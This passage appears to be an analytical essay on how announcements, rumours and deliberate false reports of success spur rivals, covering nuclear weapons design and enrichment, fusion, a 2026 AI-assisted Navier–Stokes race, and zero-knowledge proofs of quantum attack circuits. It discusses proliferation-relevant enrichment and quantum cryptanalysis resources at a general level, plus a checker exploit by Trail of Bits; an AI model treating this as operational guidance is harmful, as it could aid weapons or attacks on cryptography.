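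The physicists submitted their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory tested it on paper the following April, and James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the technical exchanges, eventually told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a lorry. Two of the physicists' predictions did not match the results from Livermore's own programs, and the reviewers thought that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted.

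The experiment left out most of what had delayed Britain. Under its rules, the designers assumed that someone could make any material in any shape, so nobody had to cast explosives, find a crucible or produce plutonium. The laboratory estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost a real country about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

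The result therefore contradicts only part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Good physicists could design a basic bomb on paper without learning from experienced designers, but Livermore did not show that anyone could build the bomb from their drawings.

The experimenters thought they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos: "knowing that a bomb could be built", and two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two, because it had no comparison group with the same publications but no knowledge of Hiroshima.

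They knew they could succeed, but not how long it would take. Late in 1965 they had a complete early design and thought they could finish a better one in "a month or two". They later wrote that they would have submitted the early design if they had known how long the better one would take.

They also recorded accidental hints. Once, a colleague began telling Dobson how surprised he had been by the importance of radiation in thermonuclear weapons, and Dobson quickly cut him off and left. Another time, a secretary rushed to collect notices of a seminar on an americium isotope because someone had sent them out before they were declassified. The physicists learned from the commotion that the isotope mattered to the laboratory, much as Soviet readers had learned about reactor poisoning from the sentence missing from the Smyth Report.

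### How centrifuges lowered the cost

The resources a rival needs can also shrink. Separating uranium-235 was the most expensive part of the Manhattan Project, partly because American engineers had given up on the most obvious method, the centrifuge. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier form moves outwards. British and Soviet engineers had abandoned the method too. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work, and it became about fifty times more efficient than the other methods.

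Ord, drawing on a 2012 study by Scott Kemp, says the improvements that made the centrifuge work were fairly minor and used existing engineering techniques. The American and Soviet wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. The American team belonged to a project that spent lavishly on other methods, so a general lack of money is a poor explanation for its failure. News of a working centrifuge might have helped more, by giving the engineers a reason to blame their design rather than the whole idea, but nobody had one yet.

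Centrifuges have spread partly through stolen designs, most famously those A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Still, if a small team with ordinary engineering skills can develop a centrifuge, cost excludes fewer countries than it did in 1945. A country's decision to pursue a bomb then depends more on whether it wants one and believes it can make one.

### The dispute over laser enrichment

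Lasers might make enrichment plants smaller still. A laser tuned to the right wavelength affects uranium-235 more than uranium-238, which lets other equipment separate them. More than twenty countries had tried this by 2010 without much success, and according to Law in Action's *Lasers for Nuclear Weapons*, most gave up largely because they could produce only tiny batches. Confirmation that laser enrichment works should have the greatest effect on the countries that gave up, because they already have some of the skills and stopped for lack of results.

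Global Laser Enrichment wanted to build a commercial plant in North Carolina using SILEX, a laser process developed in Australia. In *Nature* in March 2010, Slakey and Cohen, a physicist and an economist, urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to examine whether the technology would help other countries get nuclear bombs. They worried mainly that satellites could not detect such a small plant.

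Slakey and Cohen restated the case that July and added that, in the past, enrichment technologies had not reached rogue states until somebody had proved them industrially. On this view, a successful commercial plant would itself encourage others to try. According to a US government assessment that Slakey quotes in Raizen and Slakey's *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation*, SILEX would probably "renew interest in laser enrichment", both among countries with harmless aims and among those that wanted weapons.

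The company stood to earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but Slakey and Cohen calculated that the average American household would save at most 45 cents a month on electricity. Most of the added risk would be an externality, falling on people who were neither owners nor customers.

The company did not dispute these conclusions, but told reporters that the spread of weapons was not the NRC's business. Others argued that America could keep the technology safe. Slakey and Cohen replied that earlier enrichment methods had spread despite secrecy. Still others said that it was too late to contain laser enrichment and that some hostile country would develop it anyway. Slakey and Cohen answered that nobody had yet proved it on an industrial scale, and that even a delay was worth having.

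Countries have tended to wait for industrial proof that a technology works, but it is hard to tell why. The proof may persuade them, or a working plant may be the first thing worth stealing from. A. Q. Khan took designs, so his case supports the theft explanation better than the persuasion one.

Mark Raizen, a physicist who was developing a laser method for separating medical isotopes, thought it was unlikely to be competitive for uranium. Each element needs its own lasers and has its own chemistry, and researchers had spent years finding materials that hot uranium metal would not attack. If he is right, success with one element is weak evidence that the same approach will work with another.

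Boureston and Ferguson report in *Separation anxiety* that some analysts thought laser enrichment too difficult for countries without highly advanced technical infrastructure. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* says that a plant making enough material for at least one bomb a year might be smaller than a basketball court, but that a secret programme would still need rare expertise and powerful lasers.

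The NRC licensed the North Carolina plant in 2012, but low uranium prices stalled it. According to CSIS's *SILEX*, the company announced in September 2025 that it had completed a large-scale demonstration, while the details of the lasers and separators remain secret. On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed a different plant, at Paducah in Kentucky. That plant could supply the equivalent of 47 per cent of the enrichment American reactor operators bought in 2025, according to *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026). But the company has not made a final investment decision and does not expect commercial production before 2030.

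Slakey and Cohen's prediction therefore remains untested. A weapons programme may not need proof of commercial success, because a government that wants a few bombs can tolerate an enrichment plant that loses money. For such a government, the 2025 demonstration may already have provided the proof that mattered.

### Telling a response from a coincidence

Suppose the Kentucky plant opens in 2030 and another country unveils its own laser enrichment plant in 2031. The American success may not have caused the second one, although many people would assume it had. Growing demand for nuclear fuel gives many countries a reason to work on enrichment, and high-powered lasers have many civilian uses. Two projects that respond to the same conditions can finish close together even if neither learns anything from the other.

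The nuclear chain reaction is an example. Szilard thought of it in 1933 but kept it secret, and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently in 1934. Ord lists no one else until January 1939, when the news of fission led Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer to it almost at once. If one of them had announced the idea on the first day, the other two would have seemed to get it from him.

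In the model, a rival's success soon after a leader announces its own is only weak evidence that the announcement helped. Suppose four rivals are working on a feasible project at the rate used earlier, so that each has a 22 per cent chance of finishing in any given year. Even if none of them hears the announcement, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will finish within the next year. If the announcement makes all of them work twice as fast, the chance is 86 per cent. An observer who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely, and then saw a rival finish within the year, should raise the probability that the announcement sped up the rivals' work only from 50 to 58 per cent.

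A long delay before a rival follows is equally hard to interpret. France tested its first fission bomb more than seven years after Britain did, but Britain's success may have been part of the reason France started a bomb program at all.

A better test would compare announced discoveries with secret ones of similar difficulty and measure how long the second discovery took in each case. Landau needed about a year without any news from Szilard. The US National Security Agency probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a technique for attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. Enough cases like these would show how fast rivals catch up when they hear nothing. The comparison could still be biased, because people who think a competitor is close behind have more reason to announce early, as the French did with their neutron results in 1939. Rivals would then match announced discoveries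 sooner even if the announcements had no effect.

Dated budgets, staff lists and laboratory notebooks can help with this problem, because they may show what a rival was doing the week before the news and what it changed the week after. Historians can also compare similar rivals if they heard the news at different times or if some never heard it. A false report that rivals believed would be an even cleaner test, because there would be no working method to leak along with the news.

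## How false or mistaken reports of success set off real work

Rivals respond to what they believe about each other, whether or not it is true. The Manhattan Project was probably the most expensive response to a mistaken belief about a rival. Many of its scientists joined to stop Germany from getting the bomb first.

### The fear of a German bomb

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had largely drafted. It explained that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. It ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German diplomat, worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments on uranium. The following spring, Frisch and Peierls worked out that an aeroplane could carry a uranium bomb. They thought that Germany might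 well be building one, and that the best answer would be to threaten Germany with another.

The Allies feared that Germany would build a bomb first, though nobody had reported that it had succeeded. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany had Heisenberg and an early start. In the search model's terms, this fear mostly increased the size of the prize, because coming second to Hitler would have been a catastrophe. The Allies believed they could build a bomb because of calculations, and they hurried because they feared Germany.

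The fear lasted for most of the war. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment that made heavy water for Germany. For the Normandy landings in 1944, the Americans had Geiger counters ready in case the Germans had spread radioactive material on the beaches. By then British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large-scale project. Groves answered that he could not rely on this conclusion while there was a real chance it was wrong. His caution was reasonable given how much harm a mistake could have done, but it meant that a lack of evidence alone could never reassure him.

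Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had sent a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies across Europe. In late 1944 its chief scientist, the Dutch-American physicist Samuel Goudsmit, went through Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg. He found that the Germans had not yet made a reactor work, which Fermi had done in December 1942. Some officials in Washington suspected that the Germans had planted the papers. In April 1945 the mission reached Haigerloch and found the site of the last German reactor in a cave under a church. The Germans had hung about a ton and a half of uranium in heavy water there but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

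The discovery changed very little. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany was no longer in the race, and he was apparently the only scientist to do so. In July 1945 Szilard and about seventy colleagues in Chicago petitioned the president, pointing out that Germany's defeat had ended the danger they had been working against. But the United States was still fighting Japan, and it had already built the factories. A project that began with a mistaken belief can continue after the mistake is discovered, because a government deciding whether to go on compares the prize with only the remaining cost. In this case, most of the money had already been spent.

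### Perón's announcement and Spitzer's chair lift

Germany at least had a uranium project, whereas Argentina had no working method. Yet on 24 March 1951, President Juan Perón told a press conference that his country had achieved "the controlled liberation of atomic energy" from hydrogen. He meant controlled fusion, which joins light nuclei gradually enough to run a power station. According to TIME's *Perón's Atom* (1951), he barred the foreign press.

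*Proyecto Huemul*, published by the international fusion project ITER, traces the claim to Ronald Richter, an obscure Austrian-born physicist. He had persuaded Perón's government to build him a laboratory on an island in an Andean lake, at a cost of about 250 million euros in today's money. In February 1951 he fed hydrogen into an electric arc, took a reading on a Geiger counter and reported a "net positive result". Perón promised energy in half-litre bottles, like milk. Physicists abroad soon dismissed the claim. They had nothing to check because Richter never published any part of his experiments, according to a letter in Physics Today's *More on the value of Ronald Richter's work*.

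Lyman Spitzer, a 36-year-old astrophysicist at Princeton, was among those who heard the news. DeVorkin's interview *Lyman Spitzer* (1977) gives his account. He had already agreed to join the physicist John Wheeler in studying fusion for the hydrogen bomb, and had told his father a little about it, though nothing secret. The day before Spitzer left for a skiing holiday in Aspen, his father phoned to say that the Argentines seemed to have got ahead of him. Spitzer read the report in the *New York Times*, which also quoted leading physicists who thought the claim impossible. While riding the chair lifts, he began to ask himself how it could be done.

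The difficulty is holding a gas at many millions of degrees without letting it touch anything. At that temperature the gas is a plasma, made of charged particles, so a magnetic field can steer it. But in a simple ring-shaped field the particles drift to the wall. Spitzer proposed a device he called a stellarator, which twists the ring into a figure eight so that the drift in one half largely cancels the drift in the other.

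Hammett (2024), in *Lyman Spitzer's Legacy of Innovation in the Quest for Fusion Energy*, reports that Spitzer described his idea to the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 May 1951 and submitted a proposal the next day, seven weeks after Perón spoke. In July the commission gave him $50,000 for a year's work. He and a fellow theorist, Martin Schwarzschild, wound the copper coils of the first stellarator by hand, and it was running by 1953. The project grew into the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which is still one of the main centres of fusion research.

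OSTI's *Origins of U.S. International Fusion Collaborations*, a US Department of Energy page, describes Spitzer reading about fusion in Argentina and wondering how Richter had done it, which makes it sound as though he believed the report. By his own account, he had seen the experts' dismissals and wondered how anyone might do it. If so, the announcement hardly changed how feasible he thought fusion was. It drew his attention to a question he was unusually ready to answer, since he had been studying hot gas between the stars for years and had recently heard the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén lecture on plasmas. This is closer to Bostrom's attention hazard than to confirmation, so a report can set off work even when the person who does the work thinks it is false.

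Spitzer might well have started thinking about controlled fusion without Richter's claim. He was due to start work on fusion bombs that summer, and in Moscow Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov had been working on magnetic confinement since 1950, so this may be another case of simultaneous discovery. The Soviet government approved a fusion programme in early May 1951, and Soviet physicists later recalled that the news from Argentina had hurried the decision. In both countries, the false report seems to have helped physicists who were already close to the idea, but it had no visible effect on the many others who read the same newspapers.

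Richter's own project did not last. Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) relayed an unconfirmed report that the government had dismissed all three hundred workers and arrested him. Edward Teller, whom ITER quotes, thought one line of Richter's writing suggested a genius and the next a madman. It is still unclear whether Richter was a fraud or sincerely mistaken, but it made no difference to Spitzer.

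### The Navier–Stokes rumour

In September 2026 a mistaken rumour led a company to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included them in its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point at which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official statement allows four answers: in versions A and B the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid, and in C and D it can break down under a smooth outside force. The Euler equations are the same equations without viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, and mathematicians regard them as a step towards the full problem.

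Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by the AI company Anthropic, had been working privately on such breakdowns for about a year. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that they started from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method, called forcing, which uses the outside force to cause the breakdown. They relied heavily on AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 August they got a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. The computer program Lean verified it, but hardly anyone could have read it, so they began rewriting it before announcing it.

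*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that OpenAI began training an internal model on 28 August, which turned out to be exceptionally good at mathematics. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the new model on all the open ones and a few other important questions.

OpenAI's researchers ran many copies of the model as agents, which could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups of agents got versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others got C and D. The researchers also set some easier problems, including the Euler equations with no outside force. To their surprise, nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof.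 It also used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch, a group of about 10,000 agents proved C and D. Producing a version that Lean could check took another 17 hours.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the agents' total output on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run.

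On 6 September OpenAI still believed that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved Navier–Stokes, and it offered them a joint announcement that would credit them with solving it first. It had spent millions of dollars catching up with the proof it thought they had. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck was surprised to learn on a call with Buckmaster that they had solved the Euler problem instead.

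### What the rumour contributed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company tried the problem because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one, and "we were curious if ours could do it too". But OpenAI's new model was four days old when the rumour arrived, and a company with a model that good at mathematics would surely have tried it on famous open problems before long. The rumour probably made the attempt earlier and bigger. It did not give OpenAI the ability to solve the problem. Many other people could read the same rumours online, and they did not have a proof by the weekend.

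The rumour also worked differently from confirmation that a bomb is possible. Mathematicians already expected the Navier–Stokes problem to have an answer, one way or the other, but they did not know whether anyone could find it soon. The rumour that an AI model had solved a Millennium problem suggested that current models could do such things, which in the search model raises the estimate of L, the rate of success. Although the rumour was false, it exaggerated something true, since AI models had just helped to settle a closely related problem. Unlike Perón's announcement, it therefore moved estimates in roughly the right direction.

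OpenAI says it turned to Navier–Stokes because of its own Euler proof, which would have been a good reason but perhaps not the only one. The company also says the rumour led it to believe that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, so at some point it must have linked the rumour to that problem. The Euler proof took about 50 of the 88 hours, so OpenAI changed its plan on about 3 September at the earliest. According to TNW, Bubeck says Alpöge had contacted an OpenAI employee on the 2nd. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) says that Buckmaster wrote to an OpenAI mathematician on the 3rd. Buckmaster specialises in the equations of fluids, so anyone who connected his name with the rumour could have guessed which Millennium problem it meant.

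### Did more than a rumour reach OpenAI?

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI had received information about his and Alpöge's progress before it sent its first prompt, and that the company then concentrated on forcing. He found the choice suspicious because hardly anyone else was attacking the problem that way. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and he asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from those drafts.

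OpenAI denies using the pair's work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes Bubeck: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." TNW reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that neither people nor AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. The company concedes it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

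The mathematical evidence for a leak is mixed. Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used a completely different approach from the pair's, but Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar approach to theirs. Versions C and D of the official problem include a force, OpenAI says it gave its agents every version, and the agents could have found the earlier work on forcing that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published. This seems enough to explain the similarity without a leak, but it does not rule one out. The agents' logs would help to settle the question, but as of September OpenAI had not released them. If Buckmaster is right, the company had a hint about the method as well as a rumour, so the episode is weaker evidence of the effect of a rumour alone.

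The pair would have found it hard to correct the mistake. In his message of 3 September, Buckmaster said people seemed confused about which problem the rumour concerned, but he did not say which one he had solved. OpenAI asked for details to avoid competing. If he had replied "Euler, with a smooth force", OpenAI would have learned that Navier–Stokes was still open and where the pair had made progress. A developer often can't deny an exaggerated rumour without revealing what it has really done.

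The race caused problems for other people too. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted weeks to make their proofs readable, but they rushed them out just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI published the next morning. The two sides also quarrelled over credit. Buckmaster says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name left off, and Bubeck says that he was only discussing a paper about OpenAI's own proof. The Pioneer reports that 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration that Friday saying that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics. Willison asks whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to find it first, though in this case believing that one existed was enough.

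### Operation Shocker and the risk of bluffing

Some false reports are deliberate. In Operation Shocker, which began in 1959 and ran for more than twenty years, the FBI and the US Army used an American sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, as a double agent against Soviet military intelligence. In the 1960s he handed over thousands of pages about American chemical weapons. Most were genuine, which made the false ones believable. The false pages suggested that the United States had succeeded with a nerve agent that its chemists had given up on. The planners hoped that Soviet chemists would waste years trying to develop it.

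The journalist David Wise, who made the operation public in 2000, suggested that it may have backfired by encouraging the Soviet research that later produced the Novichok nerve agents. The evidence for this is thin. Nobody has published a Soviet document linking the operation to that research, and the Soviet Union already had a large chemical weapons programme with its own reasons to seek better agents. The risk is still real, because one team may solve a problem that another could not.

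Suppose, in the search model, that the deceiver has tried and failed, and thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that the project is feasible. Its false documents lead the rival to believe the chance is 0.5, so the rival searches for up to five and a half years. The deceiver then estimates a 7.5 per cent chance that the rival succeeds and a 92.5 per cent chance that it wastes about 5.5 units of money. Even if the deceiver counts every unit the rival wastes as its own gain, it expects to lose from the deception if the rival's success would do it more than about 68 units of harm, which is more than three times the prize and which a new weapon in an enemy's hands could easily do.

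A bluff meant to frighten off a rival carries a similar risk. With the earlier numbers, a search is worthwhile only if the probability of feasibility times the prize exceeds 4. A sceptic that sees a 0.1 chance of winning 20 gets a product of 2 and stays out. A developer that has achieved very little then announces that it has nearly succeeded. The sceptic raises the probability to 0.5 but assumes that the developer's lead has cut the prize to 10. The product is now 5, so the sceptic starts work. To keep it out, the bluffer would have had to convince it that the prize had fallen below 8. Unlike an honest leader that provokes a competitor this way, the bluffer has no head start.

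Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s backfired. He meant to intimidate the United States, and he helped convince many Americans that they had fallen behind. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but the United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. The boasts were only one cause of this buildup. Others included rivalry between the American armed services.

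A bluff is less likely to set off new work when the rival already has the technology. At a 1958 conference in Geneva, where both sides displayed their fusion research, American physicists were surprised to see a Soviet stellarator. Hammett quotes one of them, Marshall Rosenbluth, who later heard from a Soviet colleague that it was a fake. The head of the Soviet experiments had learned of Spitzer's invention of the stellarator and did not want the Americans to show anything his own side had not thought of. The Americans had already been building stellarators for five years, so the exhibit could at most encourage them to continue.

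## Proving a claim without revealing the method

False reports are easy to make, so a developer with a real result may struggle to convince anyone without showing how it works. Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy avoided this problem by holding contests. Scipione del Ferro of Bologna had found a rule for solving one kind of cubic equation, x³ + px = q. He kept it secret but taught it to his pupil Antonio Maria Fior. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, who taught mathematics in Venice, and each man set the other thirty problems.

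Anyone could check an answer by substituting it into the equation, and a solver who had not chosen the problems could not have prepared the answers. The rule stayed hidden, although the pattern of roots in an exact answer would have been a strong hint. Tartaglia had no such hint. By his own account, he did not fear Fior until he heard that Fior had boasted of being taught the rule by a great mathematician thirty years before. Tartaglia then put all his effort into finding a rule and found one on the night of 12 February. He solved all thirty of his problems within two hours, while Fior solved hardly any of his.

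Astronomers used anagrams to claim credit for discoveries they were not ready to publish. In the summer of 1610, Galileo sent out a 37-letter anagram of a Latin sentence in which he reported seeing the highest planet, Saturn, as three bodies. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a line about two moons of Mars instead. The anagram hid Galileo's discovery but did not commit him to one claim, because he could have said later that Kepler's sentence was the one he meant.

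A sealed note commits its author to its contents as long as people trust whoever keeps it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had refused Szilard's pact of silence in the spring of 1939, left a sealed note with the French Academy of Sciences that October. It described how to produce a chain reaction in uranium, and the Academy opened it after the war.

Cryptographers now use a commitment for the same purpose, which needs no trusted keeper. The author runs a file through a hash function such as SHA-256 and publishes the resulting 64-character code. Nobody knows how to work back from the code to the file, or how to find a second file with the same code. If outsiders might guess the contents, the author adds random characters to the file before hashing it, so that they can't test their guesses against the code. When the author releases the file, anyone can run the function again and compare the codes.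 But a commitment proves only that the author had a certain file on a certain date, and outsiders can't tell from the code alone whether that file contains a breakthrough or nonsense.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Combine Two Beautiful Proof Methods* (2024) describes it as one of the two most important inventions of a period when computer scientists were rethinking what a proof could be.

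Wellerstein (2016), in *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance*, explains the aim with the children's puzzle *Where's Waldo?* Suppose you have found Waldo on a crowded page and want to prove it to a friend without spoiling the game. You cover the page with a large sheet of paper that has a small hole showing only Waldo. Your friend sees him but cannot tell where on the page he is. But you could have slipped a different page under the sheet, so a suspicious friend should not believe you.

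In 1989, the cryptographer Jean-Jacques Quisquater and his colleagues used a story to explain how someone can prove a claim without revealing the method. A cave has a ring-shaped tunnel with a locked door at the far end, and Peggy says she can open the door. She enters by the left or right passage while Victor waits outside, where he can't see which one she takes. He then walks up to the fork and shouts which passage she must come out of. If she can open the door, she can always comply. If she can't, she can comply only when she happened to enter by the passage he names, which is half the time. Someone who can't open the door has about one chance in a million of passing twenty rounds.

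Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the checker accepts it.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no trick will convince the checker, except with some tiny probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** a program that doesn't have the secret, called a simulator, can produce records of the exchange that nobody can tell from real ones.

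Suppose Victor films all twenty rounds. A simulator, meaning someone who can't open the door, could make an equally good film by staging about forty rounds with a friend and cutting the failures. Victor could therefore have made such a film without Peggy, so he can't learn from it how to open the door. He is convinced only because he knows that he chose the passages and that nobody edited the film.

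The definition of zero knowledge applies only to true statements. The simulator is given a true statement and is used to show that the exchange reveals nothing more, so the guarantee does not hide the fact that the statement is true. In a race, that fact may be the valuable part. The sceptical rival in the search model, who put the chance that the project was feasible at 0.1, gained 16 from learning that it was, and would gain the same from a zero-knowledge proof. The proof is better confirmation than an ordinary announcement because the rival no longer has to allow for a bluff. A statement precise enough for a machine to check will usually also contain exact performance figures, which give the rival a target.

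### What Google proved in March 2026

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet. A user picks a secret number, the private key, and adds a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times to get another point, the public key. Ordinary computers can't feasibly work back from the public key to the private key. A large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one yet.

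Engineers measure the resources such an attack needs mainly by counting logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, each made up of hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the computation takes. Most of the computation consists of adding points on the curve, so a circuit that performs one addition with fewer qubits or gates reduces the resources needed for the whole attack.

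In mid-2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a much more efficient circuit. He recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he had published similar improvements before, but this time he met objections to publishing. The eventual compromise was to publish a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits existed. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced two circuits at the end of March 2026 in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. One adds two points on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses, with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The other uses up to 1,425 qubits but only 2.1 million gates.

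A full attack needs 28 of these additions, each of which also requires three table lookups of 65,536 gates. An attack using the first circuit therefore needs 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, which is within the 90 million that Babbush and colleagues quote. The best earlier design with a comparable gate count needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a superconducting machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could find the private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key, if it had done the first half of the computation in advance.

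They gave three main reasons for publishing in this unusual form. They thought that detailed circuits might help criminals or hostile states, and that defenders needed the resource estimates because people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off changing their cryptography. They also worried that an unsupported claim could itself do harm, since the value of a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence. Babbush and Neven (2026) added in Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that the company had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow its example.

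The proof works by running a checking program on the secret circuit:

1. The program computes the circuit's SHA-256 hash and makes it public. This is the commitment, and it ties the proof to one particular circuit.
2. It feeds the circuit's own bytes into a second hash function, which turns them into 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and checks that each sum is correct. An ordinary computer can do this because point addition is ordinary arithmetic, and the circuit uses only a restricted set of quantum operations.
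4. It counts the qubits and gates and stops with an error if they exceed the stated limits.

Software called SP1 then produces a short proof that somebody ran this program on some circuit and that it finished without an error. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

Babbush and colleagues chose 9,024 tests to make cheating infeasible. Shor's algorithm still works if the circuit gets a few sums wrong, so they set out to show only that the circuit is right at least 99 per cent of the time. A circuit that fails on more than 1 per cent of inputs passes 9,024 random tests with a probability of at most 0.99^9,024, or about 1 in 2^130. The probability has to be this small because the test inputs depend on the circuit, so a cheat could keep making harmless changes to a faulty circuit, getting new tests each time, until it passed. That would take about 2^130 attempts, which is more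 than any computer could make.

Smaller error rates are easier to hide. Entrants in a later public contest with the same kind of test hid them by adding pairs of gates that cancel out until they got a set of tests their circuits could pass. One leading circuit fails on about 0.19 per cent of inputs, so it should pass roughly once in 30 million tries. This doesn't break Google's guarantee, which allows an error rate of up to 1 per cent, but it shows that a circuit can pass all 9,024 tests and still fail on some inputs.

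Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their statement revealed that they ran an ordinary reversible circuit on quantum data and added points in batches, a technique called windowed arithmetic. They considered neither surprising, since recent work on the problem had used both. They also published how the number of qubits grows with key size, at about 4.5 qubits per bit.

### How Trail of Bits forged a better proof

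Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that beat Google's on every measure. The company claimed a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which is absurd, but Google's software accepted the proof. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company's researcher Keegan Ryan had found mistakes in the checking program, and that the company had made no quantum breakthrough.

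To save computing time, Google's programmers had switched off some safety checks. The program therefore accepted operations with invalid code numbers, some of which made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. Ryan's circuit actually executed about six million Toffoli gates. The program also didn't check that the inputs and the output of an operation were different qubits, so Ryan could erase a qubit by using it for all three. His circuit would not have worked as a quantum circuit, because a quantum computer can't erase a qubit in the middle of such a calculation.

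The proof system was mathematically sound. It correctly proved that a program, the checker, had run on a secret file without an error, but the checker did not test quite what its authors thought it did. Google fixed the mistakes, and Trail of Bits says that they don't affect the company's scientific claims. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and the people who write the checker rather than in the judgment of experts in the field. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published the checker and documented it well.

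The forgery also shows that an outsider could work out from the qubit count where Google's improvement had to be. Ryan, who was new to quantum circuits, did so within two weeks of the announcement. Even with both tricks, his first complete circuit needed 1,288 qubits, which was 113 too many to match Google's smaller one. To close the gap, he studied the published literature on division, the most resource-intensive step. He noticed that the usual quantum method of division needs an extra qubit for each of about 512 steps, and that Google could not have reached its totals without avoiding this.

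### Schrottenloher's circuits

On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, a researcher at Inria in Rennes published full designs for circuits that do the same job. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes one with 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million. They use slightly more qubits and about a tenth fewer gates than the limits Google had proved.

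The central idea is in how the circuit divides, which it does with a version of Euclid's algorithm that repeatedly halves, subtracts and swaps a pair of numbers until they reach 0 and 1. Earlier circuits carried a second pair of numbers through the same steps to build up the answer. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs the algorithm on one pair alone and logs each step. The numbers shrink as the log grows, so the log can be stored in the qubits they free. The circuit then replays the log on the other number to multiply or divide it, and finally runs the first stage backwards to erase the log.

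For an n-bit key, the log takes about 2.36n qubits and the pair of numbers in the replay takes another 2n. Together they take 4.36n, or about 1,115 qubits for a 256-bit key, and some padding and working space bring the total to 1,192. Anyone who worked this out could compare the result with Google's 4.5n and conclude that their approach was probably right.

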